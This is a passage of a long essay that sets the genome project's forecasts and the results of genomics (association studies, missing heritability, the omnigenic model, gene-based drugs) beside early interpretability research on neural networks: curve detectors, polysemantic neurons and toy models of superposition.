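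The ENCODE consortium measured up to 12 histone modifications and variants in 46 cell types, and methylation at about 1.2 million sites in each of 82 cell lines and tissues. At 96% of those sites, methylation differed in at least one cell type or tissue. From the histone marks near the start of a gene, the consortium could predict most of the variation in how much RNA cells made from different genes. It called this a correlation. The prediction would work whether a mark switched a gene on or the cell left the mark behind when copying the gene into RNA. Kellis and colleagues later wrote that biochemical signatures are often a consequence of function rather than its cause.

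ENCODE relied heavily on cell lines, some of them from cancers. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health started the Roadmap Epigenomics programme to map epigenetic marks in normal human tissues and cells, so that researchers studying a disease would have a healthy reference. In 2015 its scientists published maps for 111 types of tissue and cell.

The maps soon helped geneticists interpret DNA variants linked to diseases and other traits. Thousands of these variants were known by then, mostly outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and geneticists often could not say what they did. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites the Roadmap results among several showing that variants linked to autoimmune diseases are especially common in DNA that is active in immune cells. These results indicate which cells to study, but they do not identify the gene or show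 how the variant causes harm.

### Association studies and the missing heritability

Those links came from genome-wide association studies, which became common from about 2006. Researchers use a chip to read the DNA of thousands of people at several hundred thousand to more than a million positions where people commonly differ by a single base. At each position, they check whether people with one version are taller, or more often diabetic, than people with the other. Testing a million positions at the usual 5% level would give about 50,000 false alarms by chance. Researchers therefore report a link only if the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance is below $0.05 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the real cause may be a variant near the one on the chip.

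Height was a good test because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. *From Galton to GWAS* (2010) reports that the heights of identical twins correlate at about 0.8 to 0.9, even when the twins grow up apart. The correlation is about half as strong between siblings, or between parents and children. Geneticists use such comparisons to estimate the heritability of height at about 80%, which means that genetic differences account for about 80% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in height in a population. Because heritability describes differences among people, the figure doesn't mean that 80% of any one person's height comes from genes.

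In 2008 three research groups published large studies of height, the biggest with more than 30,000 people. Together, they found about 40 variants, which explained only 5% of the variance. In *The case of the missing heritability* (Nature, 2008), Brendan Maher put this in centimetres. If the tallest 5% of people are 29 cm taller than the shortest 5%, genetic differences should account for about 27 cm of that, and the known variants for only about 6 cm. (Six centimetres is more than 5% of 29 because variance goes by squares: $29 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 6.5$.)

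The difference between what family studies attribute to inheritance and what identified variants explain is the missing heritability. A short calculation shows how it arises. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all copies of the genome in a population carry a certain variant, and each copy of the variant adds $\beta$ to a person's height, measured in standard deviations. Everyone has two copies of the genome and so carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of the variant. The variance of that number is $2p(1-p)$. Multiplying by the square of the effect gives the share of the variance in height that the variant explains:

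$$2p(1-p)\beta^2$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.05$, or about a third of a centimetre, this comes to $0.48 \times 0.0025 = 0.0012$, or 0.12%. Forty such variants would explain 4.8%, very close to what the studies had found. Reaching 80% would take about 670 of them ($0.80 / 0.0012 \approx 667$). Because the effect is squared, it would take four times as many variants if each were half as strong, and a study would need roughly four times as many people to detect each one.

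Height was no exception. Francis Collins himself was the second author of a review of the problem. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, compared several traits:

| Trait | DNA regions found | Share of heritability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration (an eye disease) | 5 | 50% |
| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% |
| Lupus | 6 | 15% |
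| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% |
| Height | 40 | 5% |
| Early heart attack | 9 | 2.8% |
| Fasting blood sugar | 4 | 1.5% |

The studies measured heritability in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For height, the 5% is a share of all variation, equal to about 6% of the heritable part. Still, the figures fit poorly with what geneticists had expected. The 18 regions for type 2 diabetes outnumbered the five to ten or so genes that Collins and colleagues had suggested in 2000, but these regions explained only 6% of the heritability. Most of the common variants that researchers found raised the risk of disease by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5, far less than in Collins's story of John.

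Manolio and colleagues pointed out in the studies' defence that few researchers had expected to find most of the variants at once. They suggested that the rest of the heritability might lie in many more variants with still smaller effects, in rare variants that the chips missed, in longer stretches of DNA that some people lack or have in extra copies, or in interactions between genes. Family studies might also have overstated heritability by ignoring the environment that relatives share. Others suggested that parents might pass on epigenetic marks along with their DNA, in which case biologists would have needed to look beyond the DNA sequence even to explain inheritance.

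For height, at least, much of the answer was simpler. Most of the influential variants were on the chips, or close to variants that were, but each had too small an effect to pass the strict threshold. Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, estimated the variants' combined effect instead of testing them one at a time. They took 3,925 people who were not close relatives and measured how similar each pair was across 294,831 variants. Some pairs were slightly more similar than others, and the researchers checked how far those pairs were also more alike in height. They estimated that all the variants together explained 45% of the variance in height, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

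The search for variants was mostly just delayed, and studying more people with better chips could fix that. By 2017, Boyle and colleagues considered the mystery largely solved. But knowing that thousands of variants affect height doesn't explain how any of them does so. More than 80% of the variants that Manolio and colleagues reviewed lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and to explain those, researchers had to go back to studying enhancers and cell types.

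### If every gene matters

By 2014 researchers had linked 697 places in the genome to height, and these explained 16% of the variance in height. Boyle and colleagues then compared the apparent effects of variants that had missed the threshold for statistical significance across two studies. The effects were in the same direction more often than they would be by chance if the variants had no effect, even for variants that looked like noise when tested singly. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height, and that most stretches of 100,000 bases contain at least one. The typical variant in the genome was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm.

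They found a similar spread in disease. In schizophrenia, a group of genes' share of the heritability depended mainly on how many genes it contained, and the largest group, a catch-all category for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most. Genes active in the nervous system contributed somewhat more than their share, but the variants linked to schizophrenia were not concentrated in the genes for a few biological pathways, as they should have been if those pathways caused the disease.

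Boyle and colleagues proposed an omnigenic model to explain this. In their model, a modest number of core genes act directly on each disease. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral, but a cell's regulatory network is so densely connected that a change in any of them slightly disturbs the core genes. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. At 100 to 1, even if each core gene contributed 20 times as much to the heritability as each peripheral gene, the peripheral genes would still account for $100 / (100 + 20)$, or five-sixths, of the total.

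*Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) turned this into a formal model. It remains a hypothesis, and its central distinction, between core and peripheral genes, is hard to define. Boyle and colleagues allowed that the line between the two may be gradual and that some diseases may have no core genes. They also had little data on how small disturbances spread through a cell, a step the model depends on.

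If the model is right, it is the extreme case of explanation by lists. The list of genes that affect a disease would include nearly all those active in the tissue, and making it more complete would explain very little. In a follow-up article of October 2017, Boyle and colleagues wrote that it was "no longer tenable" to expect a straightforward mechanism behind every variant that affects disease risk. They thought the next task was to map the regulatory networks of each type of cell in detail. This is the fourth sign of a receding target, a new layer that researchers declare necessary. But Boyle and colleagues did not think that treatments had to wait for the whole map. Core genes are promising drug targets, and researchers can find them through rare variants with large effects, even though such variants account for little of the heritability.

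### How it looked in 2010

Biologists described this pattern well before the omnigenic model. For the tenth anniversary of the draft genome, Check Hayden asked them whether they would ever fully understand an organism, or even a single cell. "It seems like we're climbing a mountain that keeps getting higher and higher," said Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at UC Berkeley. Mina Bissell, a cancer researcher, remembered famous people standing up during the genome project to say "We will understand everything after this".

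Check Hayden's best example is p53, one of the most studied proteins, which helps prevent cancer. Scientists discovered it in 1979 and at first thought it promoted tumours. In 1990 several laboratories found that it binds to DNA and controls genes, as Jacob and Monod's model would suggest. By 2010 biologists knew that it binds at thousands of sites, some far from any gene, and that splicing gives it nine forms, each with its own activities and chemical modifications. It also helps process small RNA molecules that restrain cell growth and plays a part in fertility. By then biologists had largely stopped trying to understand p53 on its own and were studying the network around it.

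Some of them hoped to understand such networks through systems biology, by cataloguing every interaction in a cell or an organ and feeding the catalogue into a computer model. They tried this with yeast, bacteria and the human liver. Check Hayden reported that none of these projects could gather all the relevant data on each interaction. Leonid Kruglyak, a geneticist then at Princeton, compared the effort to building the Large Hadron Collider without knowing any quantum mechanics, which would give physicists plenty of data but no idea how to think about it.

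A smaller project, on the cells that build a sea urchin's skeleton, had gone better. Over almost a decade, Eric Davidson's group at the California Institute of Technology switched off the transcription factors in those cells one after another and measured the effect on all the others. They produced a map of how these proteins work together to build the skeleton, which Davidson called proof that biologists can understand a system if they get hold of its moving parts. His group had studied a single process in an animal they could experiment on freely, as nobody can with people.

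Bert Vogelstein, who studies cancer genomes at Johns Hopkins University, doubted that medicine needed a complete explanation. Sequencing had shown that a patient's cancer typically has about 50 mutations, which differ from one patient to the next. This ended the hope of finding a few faulty genes to target in every patient. Researchers had begun looking for drugs that act on networks common to many cancers. Drugs that act on the cell's signalling pathways were already among the most promising new cancer treatments, although nobody fully understood the pathways.

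## What genomics has delivered, 2010 to 2026

In his Nature review of April 2010, Collins wrote that his published predictions had come true, but that the consequences for patients had "thus far been modest". They included powerful drugs for some cancers, a test that shows whether a woman with breast cancer needs chemotherapy, and reliable predictions of how people respond to a dozen or so drugs.

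Collins attributed the shortfall to people's tendency to overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones, which he called the First Law of Technology. The law may well hold for genomics, but it is a weak defence of any particular forecast because it could be used to excuse any missed date.

Others were harsher. In the New York Times article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, Wade (2010) described geneticists as "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common disease. In *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction*, a post on their blog, Weiss and Buchanan (2010) went through Collins's list item by item. They agreed that dozens of predictive tests existed but questioned their accuracy. Doctors could reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes, they wrote, but they did it with diet and exercise, which long predate genomics. Predicting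 unequal access to medicine, they added, "isn't exactly a challenge". They also pointed out that the doctor of John, the imaginary patient of 1999, already knew about his heart from his family history. In a comment under the post, Buchanan objected to a payoff that was always meant for somebody's grandchildren, because it meant that "we can expect no accountability for how this money is spent".

They had a point about the list. It mostly predicted that things would be available, which is a low bar.

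### Cheap sequencing, slow medicine

Collins's other forecasts were riskier, and the target dates for enough of them have now passed to show a pattern. In 2021, GEN asked specialists about several, including those on gene therapy, cancer, prescribing and the cost of sequencing.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US law against genetic discrimination | 2010 | Passed in 2008 |
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met, though the tests for common diseases were weak |
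| Genetic basis of most diseases understood | 2010 | Missed |
| Gene therapy successful for a few conditions | 2010 | First US approvals for inherited diseases in 2017 and 2019 |
| Cancer treatment matched to the tumour's molecular fingerprint | 2020 | Routine for some tumours, but only a minority of patients benefit |
| Genetic tests standard in prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Missed; "relatively rare" in 2021 |
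| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions | 2020 | Few; the nearest case is a group of cholesterol drugs from 2015 |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Missed; doctors still go by symptoms |
| A genome sequence for under $1,000 | 2030 | Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, claimed it in 2014 |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | About 79 in the United States in 2024 |

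GEN called the predictions "fairly accurate overall", which is generous because it did not assess those about mental illness or the genetic basis of disease. The most accurate forecast was about the price of sequencing. The first human genome cost about $400 million to sequence, according to Collins in *A genome story*, and by 2010 the price was $9,500. At that point he expected it to fall to $1,000 within three to five years, and it did.

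Cheaper sequencing changed research at once. Several laboratories had spent years and about $50 million to find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989. Collins thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could do it in a few days.

Engineers could make sequencing cheaper without knowing what any gene does, but developing a new drug requires some of that knowledge and then years of trials. According to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a 2026 review, bringing a drug to market typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion.

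Some promises failed for reasons that had little to do with biology. Testing a patient's genes before prescribing is fairly cheap, and most people carry at least one variant that affects how they respond to some drug. But doctors often don't know what to do with the results, and insurers don't always pay. For some drugs, testing also offered little benefit. Trials of the blood thinner warfarin found no benefit from using genetic tests to set the dose.

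The warfarin result comes from *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, a 2019 critique by Michael Joyner, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and Nigel Paneth, an epidemiologist at Michigan State University. They examined six ideas behind Collins's 1999 lecture and found that none had held up for common diseases. Nobody had found a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold, as one of John's did, whereas smoking raises it 20- to 100-fold. A pooled analysis of 18 studies found no evidence that learning about genetic risks changes people's behaviour the way it changed John's. A randomised trial that chose cancer drugs by the tumour's molecular profile found no advantage over conventional treatment.

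Joyner and Paneth concluded that the genome project had not affected life expectancy or any other measure of public health. Such measures are a fair test of Clinton's promise about "most, if not all" diseases, but they don't reliably show whether genomics has helped anyone. About 100,000 Americans have sickle-cell disease and about 40,000 have cystic fibrosis, and curing all of them would barely change the national average life expectancy.

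### The treatments that came, and what they owe to the project

Cancer drugs were the project's first direct benefit. In 2002 researchers at Britain's Sanger Institute, which had sequenced a large part of the human genome, found that most melanomas have a mutation in the BRAF gene. Mike Stratton, the institute's director, noted in Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* that it had taken only eight years to develop a drug against the mutant protein and show in trials that it worked. But such drugs tend to help small groups of patients. Crizotinib, a lung cancer drug that Collins praised in 2010, works in about 5% of people with the disease.

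The cholesterol drugs in the table block PCSK9, a protein that makes the liver destroy the receptors it uses to clear LDL, or "bad", cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 French researchers found an overactive version of its gene in families with very high cholesterol. In 2006 a study of Black Americans found that people with a broken copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary disease. Two such drugs reached the US market in 2015. One of them, evolocumab, lowered LDL by 59% in a trial of 27,564 patients who were already taking statins. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event, compared with 11.3% on placebo. The drug did not reduce deaths over that period.

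The project's maps and sequence made it easier to search those families' chromosomes, but as Joyner and Paneth stress, the search began with patients whom doctors had noticed, not with an association study. PCSK9 is also not a typical case. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) calls it "an outlier" among drug targets found through genetics.

The project deserves even less credit for progress against cystic fibrosis, because researchers found the gene the year before the project began. Ivacaftor, the first drug to act on the faulty protein, came in 2012 and initially suited about 4% of patients. In January 2019 Joyner and Paneth wrote that the new cystic fibrosis drugs had "modest effects but huge costs". That October, 30 years after the gene was found, US regulators approved a combination of three drugs that can help about 90% of patients.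 In its main trial, lung function (the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of normal) was about 14 points higher than on placebo, and flare-ups of lung disease were 63% less frequent. Joyner and Paneth were right about the cost, which was more than $300,000 a year, but the new combination soon made their description of the effects out of date.

A gene therapy approved in 2017 treats a rare inherited blindness, and one approved in 2019 treats spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of children. Researchers had linked the genes for both to the diseases by 1997. The goal stayed the same after that, but reaching it took at least 20 more years because it was hard to deliver a working copy of the gene safely to enough cells.

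Sickle-cell disease is the best case for the project and for studying the layers of biology that researchers turned to after it. Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, which the sickle-cell mutation does not affect, and patients who keep making some of it have a milder illness. In 2007 and 2008, association studies linked the amount that adults make to variants in BCL11A, a different gene from the one with the long-known sickle-cell mutation. Researchers then found that BCL11A's protein switches fetal haemoglobin off, and they identified the enhancer that keeps the gene active in developing red blood cells.

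The treatment, which US regulators approved in December 2023, breaks that enhancer. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells and use CRISPR to cut the enhancer at a spot where the transcription factor GATA1 binds. They destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells, which produce red cells rich in fetal haemoglobin. Of the 31 patients researchers had followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The treatment costs $2.2 million.

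An association study identified the target, relying on the genome sequence and the catalogue of common variants built on it. Research on gene regulation identified the enhancer. But CRISPR came from research on how bacteria fight viruses, and Collins's predictions did not include genome editing, as GEN noted.

### Better odds for drug developers

A few successes cannot show whether genetics helps drug development in general. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tried to measure this. They listed 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease that companies had worked on since 2000, and checked each against 81,939 known links between a gene and a trait. When the target's gene was linked to the same or a very similar disease, the pair had genetic support, as 7.3% of them did. They then compared how often supported and unsupported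 pairs went from the first human trials to the market:

$$\text{relative success} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{genetic support})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no genetic support})} = 2.6$$

About 10% of drug programmes that enter trials win approval. If about 7% of them have genetic support, the ratio implies that roughly 23% of those succeed, compared with 9% of the rest. That is a large improvement for an industry whose main cost is failed programmes, though more than three in four programmes with genetic support would still fail.

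The ratio was highest, at 3.7, for links from diseases caused by a single gene, but it was above 2 for every source of genetic evidence, including association studies. Variants with tiny effects were as useful as stronger ones. A drug can block a protein altogether, even when a variant barely changes the activity of the gene that encodes it. Small effects therefore matter much less in the search for drugs than in predicting disease, where they made association studies so disappointing.

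In most cases researchers found the genetic link after the drug programme had begun, so genetics can't be credited with all the supported drugs. Association studies, for example, pointed to the target of statins long after doctors had begun prescribing them. The 2.6 figure shows that genetic evidence can identify good targets in hindsight, but companies had hardly begun to use it in advance. Of the pairs in active trials, 4.8% had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development. *ct-validation*, a 2026 paper presenting an open-source alternative, points out that the 2.6 figure is also hard for outsiders to check because it depends on a commercial database.

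Finding more genes did not lead to proportionally more drugs either. Two large studies of type 2 diabetes raised the number of genes associated with the disease from 217 to 862. Of the 645 new genes, two (0.3%) were targets of drugs already on the market, compared with four of 19 genes (21%) that cause rare inherited conditions related to diabetes.

### How much heritability is still missing

In 2010 Collins expected that much of the missing heritability would "probably turn up as the technology advances". Much of it has for height. In 2008 about 40 variants explained 5% of the variance in height. By 2011, more than 180 explained about 10%, according to *Identification, Replication, and Fine-Mapping of Loci Associated with Adult Height*. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 5.4 million people and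 found 12,111 variants. In people of European ancestry, these explain 40% of the variance, which is nearly all that common variants can explain.

In people of other ancestries, the same variants explain only 10% to 20%. The variants have similar effects across populations, but their frequency differs, and a variant that lies close to the real cause in one population may predict it poorly in another.

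The variants lie in segments that make up about 21% of the genome. This is an enormous area to search for causes, but smaller than the omnigenic model suggested.

The chips used in most of these studies miss rare variants. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, therefore used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database. Like the 2010 study of height, theirs estimated the combined effect of all the variants, of which there were about 40 million. Averaged over 34 traits and diseases, the variants accounted for 88% of the heritability they estimated from relatives in the same database. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of this and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, no significant gap remained between the two estimates. Height still had a significant gap, because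 the sequenced variants explained 71% of the variance and 88% was attributed to inheritance.

These results place the heritability in the genome but don't identify the variants responsible. Wainschtein and colleagues could identify individual variants that explained, on average, 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of that from rare variants, or roughly $0.31 \times 68 + 0.11 \times 20 \approx 23\%$ of the heritability estimated from relatives. If missing heritability means the part that identified variants don't explain, most heritability is still missing for the average trait in this study, although larger studies can be expected to find more variants. The study covered only people of European ancestry.

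Some of the gap may exist only because twin studies overestimate heritability. They attribute the greater similarity of identical twins, compared with fraternal twins, entirely to genes, including any extra similarity that arises because people treat identical twins more alike. Ordinary siblings allow a cleaner comparison. They share half their DNA on average, but some pairs share more, and researchers can check whether those pairs are also more alike. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the blog The Infinitesimal, compares this method with two others, including the one Wainschtein and colleagues used. All three put the average heritability of the traits they covered at about 30%, whereas twin studies of such traits give 50% to 60%. The post concludes that twin studies had inflated the total. That is plausible as an average, but the studies covered different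 traits, and for body mass index the sibling method gave 39% to 55%, well above the other two.

### Predicting what a variant does

Biologists cannot test every noncoding variant in every type of cell, so they have trained neural networks to predict the results. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes in a million bases of DNA and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements like those ENCODE collected. These cover gene activity, splicing, open DNA, histone marks, bound proteins and contacts between distant stretches of DNA. To estimate a variant's effect, researchers run the model with and without the change and compare the predictions.

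*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best rival models on 25 of 26 tests of variant effect prediction. The model also reproduced a known cause of one type of leukaemia, in which a small insertion creates a binding site for a transcription factor and switches on a cancer gene 7,500 bases away.

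The model predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size. Across 17,675 variants that alter a gene's activity, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. When Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.10. The model also cannot account for an enhancer outside its million bases. It predicts effects only within the cell, and a doctor who knows that a variant makes a gene slightly more active in the liver cannot tell from that whether the patient will become ill. The model gives biologists a useful instrument for studying the regulatory layer, but it is itself a neural network, and they did not write down the rules by which it works.

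### Late, narrow or different

Only some of the promises came late. Sequencing became cheap long before Collins predicted, while gene therapy came seven years later than he predicted. The date for his largest promise, the complete transformation of therapeutic medicine, kept moving. It was originally between 2015 and 2020. In 2010 he told reporters that the early predictions were "probably a bit overblown", but that a "virtual revolution in medicine" would come in the next 10 or 20 years, which moved the date to between 2020 and 2030. *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) looked ahead to another decade of transformation.

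Much of this delay was normal for drug development, and anyone in the industry could have foreseen it. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 21 years between a genetic discovery and the approval of a drug based on it. At that pace, the first large set of association studies, in 2007, would lead to approved drugs around 2028. Andrew Witty, then head of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, said in 2010 that the great mistake had been to think that decoding the genome "would somehow yield a drug".

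The 1999 lecture described prevention for a healthy man, but the people who have gained most so far were already ill, and they gained from treatments. For a patient with cystic fibrosis or sickle-cell disease, a good treatment is worth far more than a risk estimate.

The benefits of genomics have been narrower than promised. Clinton spoke of most human diseases, and Collins of drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure, but the large benefits have gone mainly to people with rare inherited diseases or particular tumours. For common diseases, genetics has so far mostly helped researchers choose targets, and a patient's genes often add little to what a doctor can learn from family history and a few simple measurements. In 2016, Joyner forecast in the laboratory-medicine magazine CLN that there would be "some niche successes" but probably no broad transformation. Ten years later, some of the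 niches are larger than he allowed for, but he has been right about the lack of a broad transformation.

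## From single neurons to superposition, 2014 to 2022

The researchers who first tried to reverse-engineer neural networks compared themselves with the discoverers of the cell, not with the genome project. They started with image models, especially InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including about a hundred dog breeds, from a standard image collection called ImageNet.

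Each neuron in InceptionV1 takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer, and the network repeats the same calculation at every position in the image. The weights between two neurons therefore form a small grid, for example five by five, with one weight per position in the patch. Neurons near the input respond to edges and curves, and some deeper in the network respond to floppy ears or wheels. In *Thread*, the introduction to a series of articles on such networks, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) called this the original narrative of deep learning, in which each neuron combines simpler features from the previous layer into a more abstract one.

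*Curve Detectors*, a later article in the series, calls the existence of such neurons surprising, because nothing in the training explicitly favours them.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the neuron's activation. They also collect the photographs that activate the neuron most. In 2015 Google's DeepDream program used a similar method to produce dreamlike pictures, which got many people interested in what happens inside image models. In 2018 Chris Olah also began studying the weights to explain how a neuron comes to respond as it does.

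Other researchers doubted there was much to explain. Some argued that image models rely mainly on texture and that people had misread the neurons that seemed to detect objects.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, answered the sceptics by examining a few small parts of InceptionV1 very closely. They took the form of their argument from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block. Schwann's other claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong view even at that risk, and they made three speculative claims of their own:

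1. **Features** are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case, it is a single neuron.
2. **Circuits** are made of features connected by weights, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
3. **Universality**: similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

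Their best evidence for features came from curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images optimised to activate these neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The neurons also respond to curves that the researchers drew. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family became active.

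The researchers then looked at the weights. A simpler curve detector in an earlier layer raises the activation of a later one if the two have similar angles, and lowers it if the angles are opposed. Neurons for circles and spirals take the curve detectors as inputs. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later described the whole algorithm and its reconstruction.

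This is stronger evidence than the ENCODE consortium had for most of its functional elements, because it covers what a neuron is built from and how later neurons use its output, as well as when it is active. But Olah and colleagues could not fully rule out that curve detectors occasionally respond to something other than curves.

The evidence for universality was much thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image models. If the claim held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that mattered to society and hope that these stopped changing every year, which has not happened. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to a world where each species' cells have completely different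 organelles and it might make little sense to study cells in general.

The promise was that circuits would give the whole field a foundation. Claims about a circuit are testable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, claims about a model's behaviour might be broken down into claims about circuits. They set no date for this, and their essay's closing comparison with the microscope suggests it could take a long time. Scientists largely neglected the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one.

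### How the network detects a car

One of the circuits in "Zoom In" leads to a neuron that responds to cars. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to AI researchers, described it as a definition of a car in terms of windows, wheels and car bodies. Leaving out position and many smaller inputs, the neuron computes

$$a_{\text{car}} = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_{\text{window}} + w_2 x_{\text{wheel}} + w_3 x_{\text{body}} + b)$$

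where the $x$'s are the activations of three detectors in earlier layers and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Position matters too, because each of these connections is a grid of weights. The weights from the window detector are high at the top of the patch, and those from the wheel detector are high at the bottom, so a window above a wheel activates the car neuron strongly. If this account is right, an upside-down car should activate it less, which is easy to check.

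In the talk, Olah extended his comparison with a computer program, likening the pictures researchers make of each neuron to variable names and the weights to code. The name "wheel" is only a label until someone has explained how the wheel detector is computed from its inputs, and how those inputs are computed from theirs, back to the pixels. Olah said this was possible but "a lot of work", and guessed that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system.

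### Neurons with several meanings

The method works only if each neuron has one meaning, and many do not. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something subtle in common, such as a shape, by optimising images to activate the neuron. The images showed whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared property. They called neurons with several meanings polysemantic.

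Polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to interpret. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a neuron in the next layer could mean that cats matter there, or cars, or both. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, and nobody can examine them separately.

Olah and colleagues found no neuron devoted to cars in the layer after the car detector. The car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. This was odd, because the network had already separated cars from everything else. They proposed that mixing cars with dogs saved neurons for more important uses. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can determine which is present from the combination of active neurons. They named this superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,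 published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this early evidence.

"Zoom In" proposed studying neurons and also gave the main reason this might fail. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into one where every neuron had a single meaning, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. By then they had explained only a small part of one image model, whereas geneticists had the whole genome sequence before they learned how little of it they could interpret.

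### Five features in two dimensions

Language models made the problem more urgent, because neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out to show that superposition can happen and to explain when. Most of them worked at Anthropic, where Olah had moved. A similar idea had appeared earlier in research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. That research suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses might be the sum of separate embeddings, one for each sense.

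"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) could not settle whether real networks use superposition, because nobody knows what a real network's true features are. The paper also lacked a firm definition of a feature. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Defining it as any property that people understand would exclude useful properties that a network might discover but people do not yet understand. The paper provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this was slightly circular.

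In the experiment, they avoided the problem by making up the features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter one, $h$, with only $m$ numbers, and then recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

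Here $W$ is a table of weights with one column, $W_i$, for each feature. With $m = 2$, each column is an arrow on a flat sheet of paper. $W^T$ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and $b$ is a list of constants. The training program adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the error as small as possible, giving more weight to some features than to others:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

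where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The recovery step multiplies the input by $W^T W$, whose entries are the overlaps $W_i \cdot W_j$ between arrows. If two arrows are at right angles, their overlap is zero and neither feature disturbs the other. But a sheet of paper has room for only two arrows at right angles, and a space with $m$ dimensions has room for $m$. If the network lacks the ReLU, it never gains by storing more than $m$ features. Adding the ReLU changes this, but only if the features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of varying importance with $m = 2$ and got these results:

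| Chance that each feature is present | Inputs with exactly one feature, among those with any | What the network stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 20% | 61% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite arrows |
| 10% | 80% | All five, as a pentagon |

The middle column is calculated from the chance $p$ in the first column. Exactly one of the five features is present with probability $5p(1-p)^4$, and at least one is present with probability $1-(1-p)^5$. The percentage is the first probability divided by the second.

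That column explains why rare features make overlap cheap. Suppose that only feature $i$ is present, at full strength ($x_i = 1$). Its arrow also produces a false signal for every other feature $j$, equal to the overlap of their arrows. Summed over all the features, the error is

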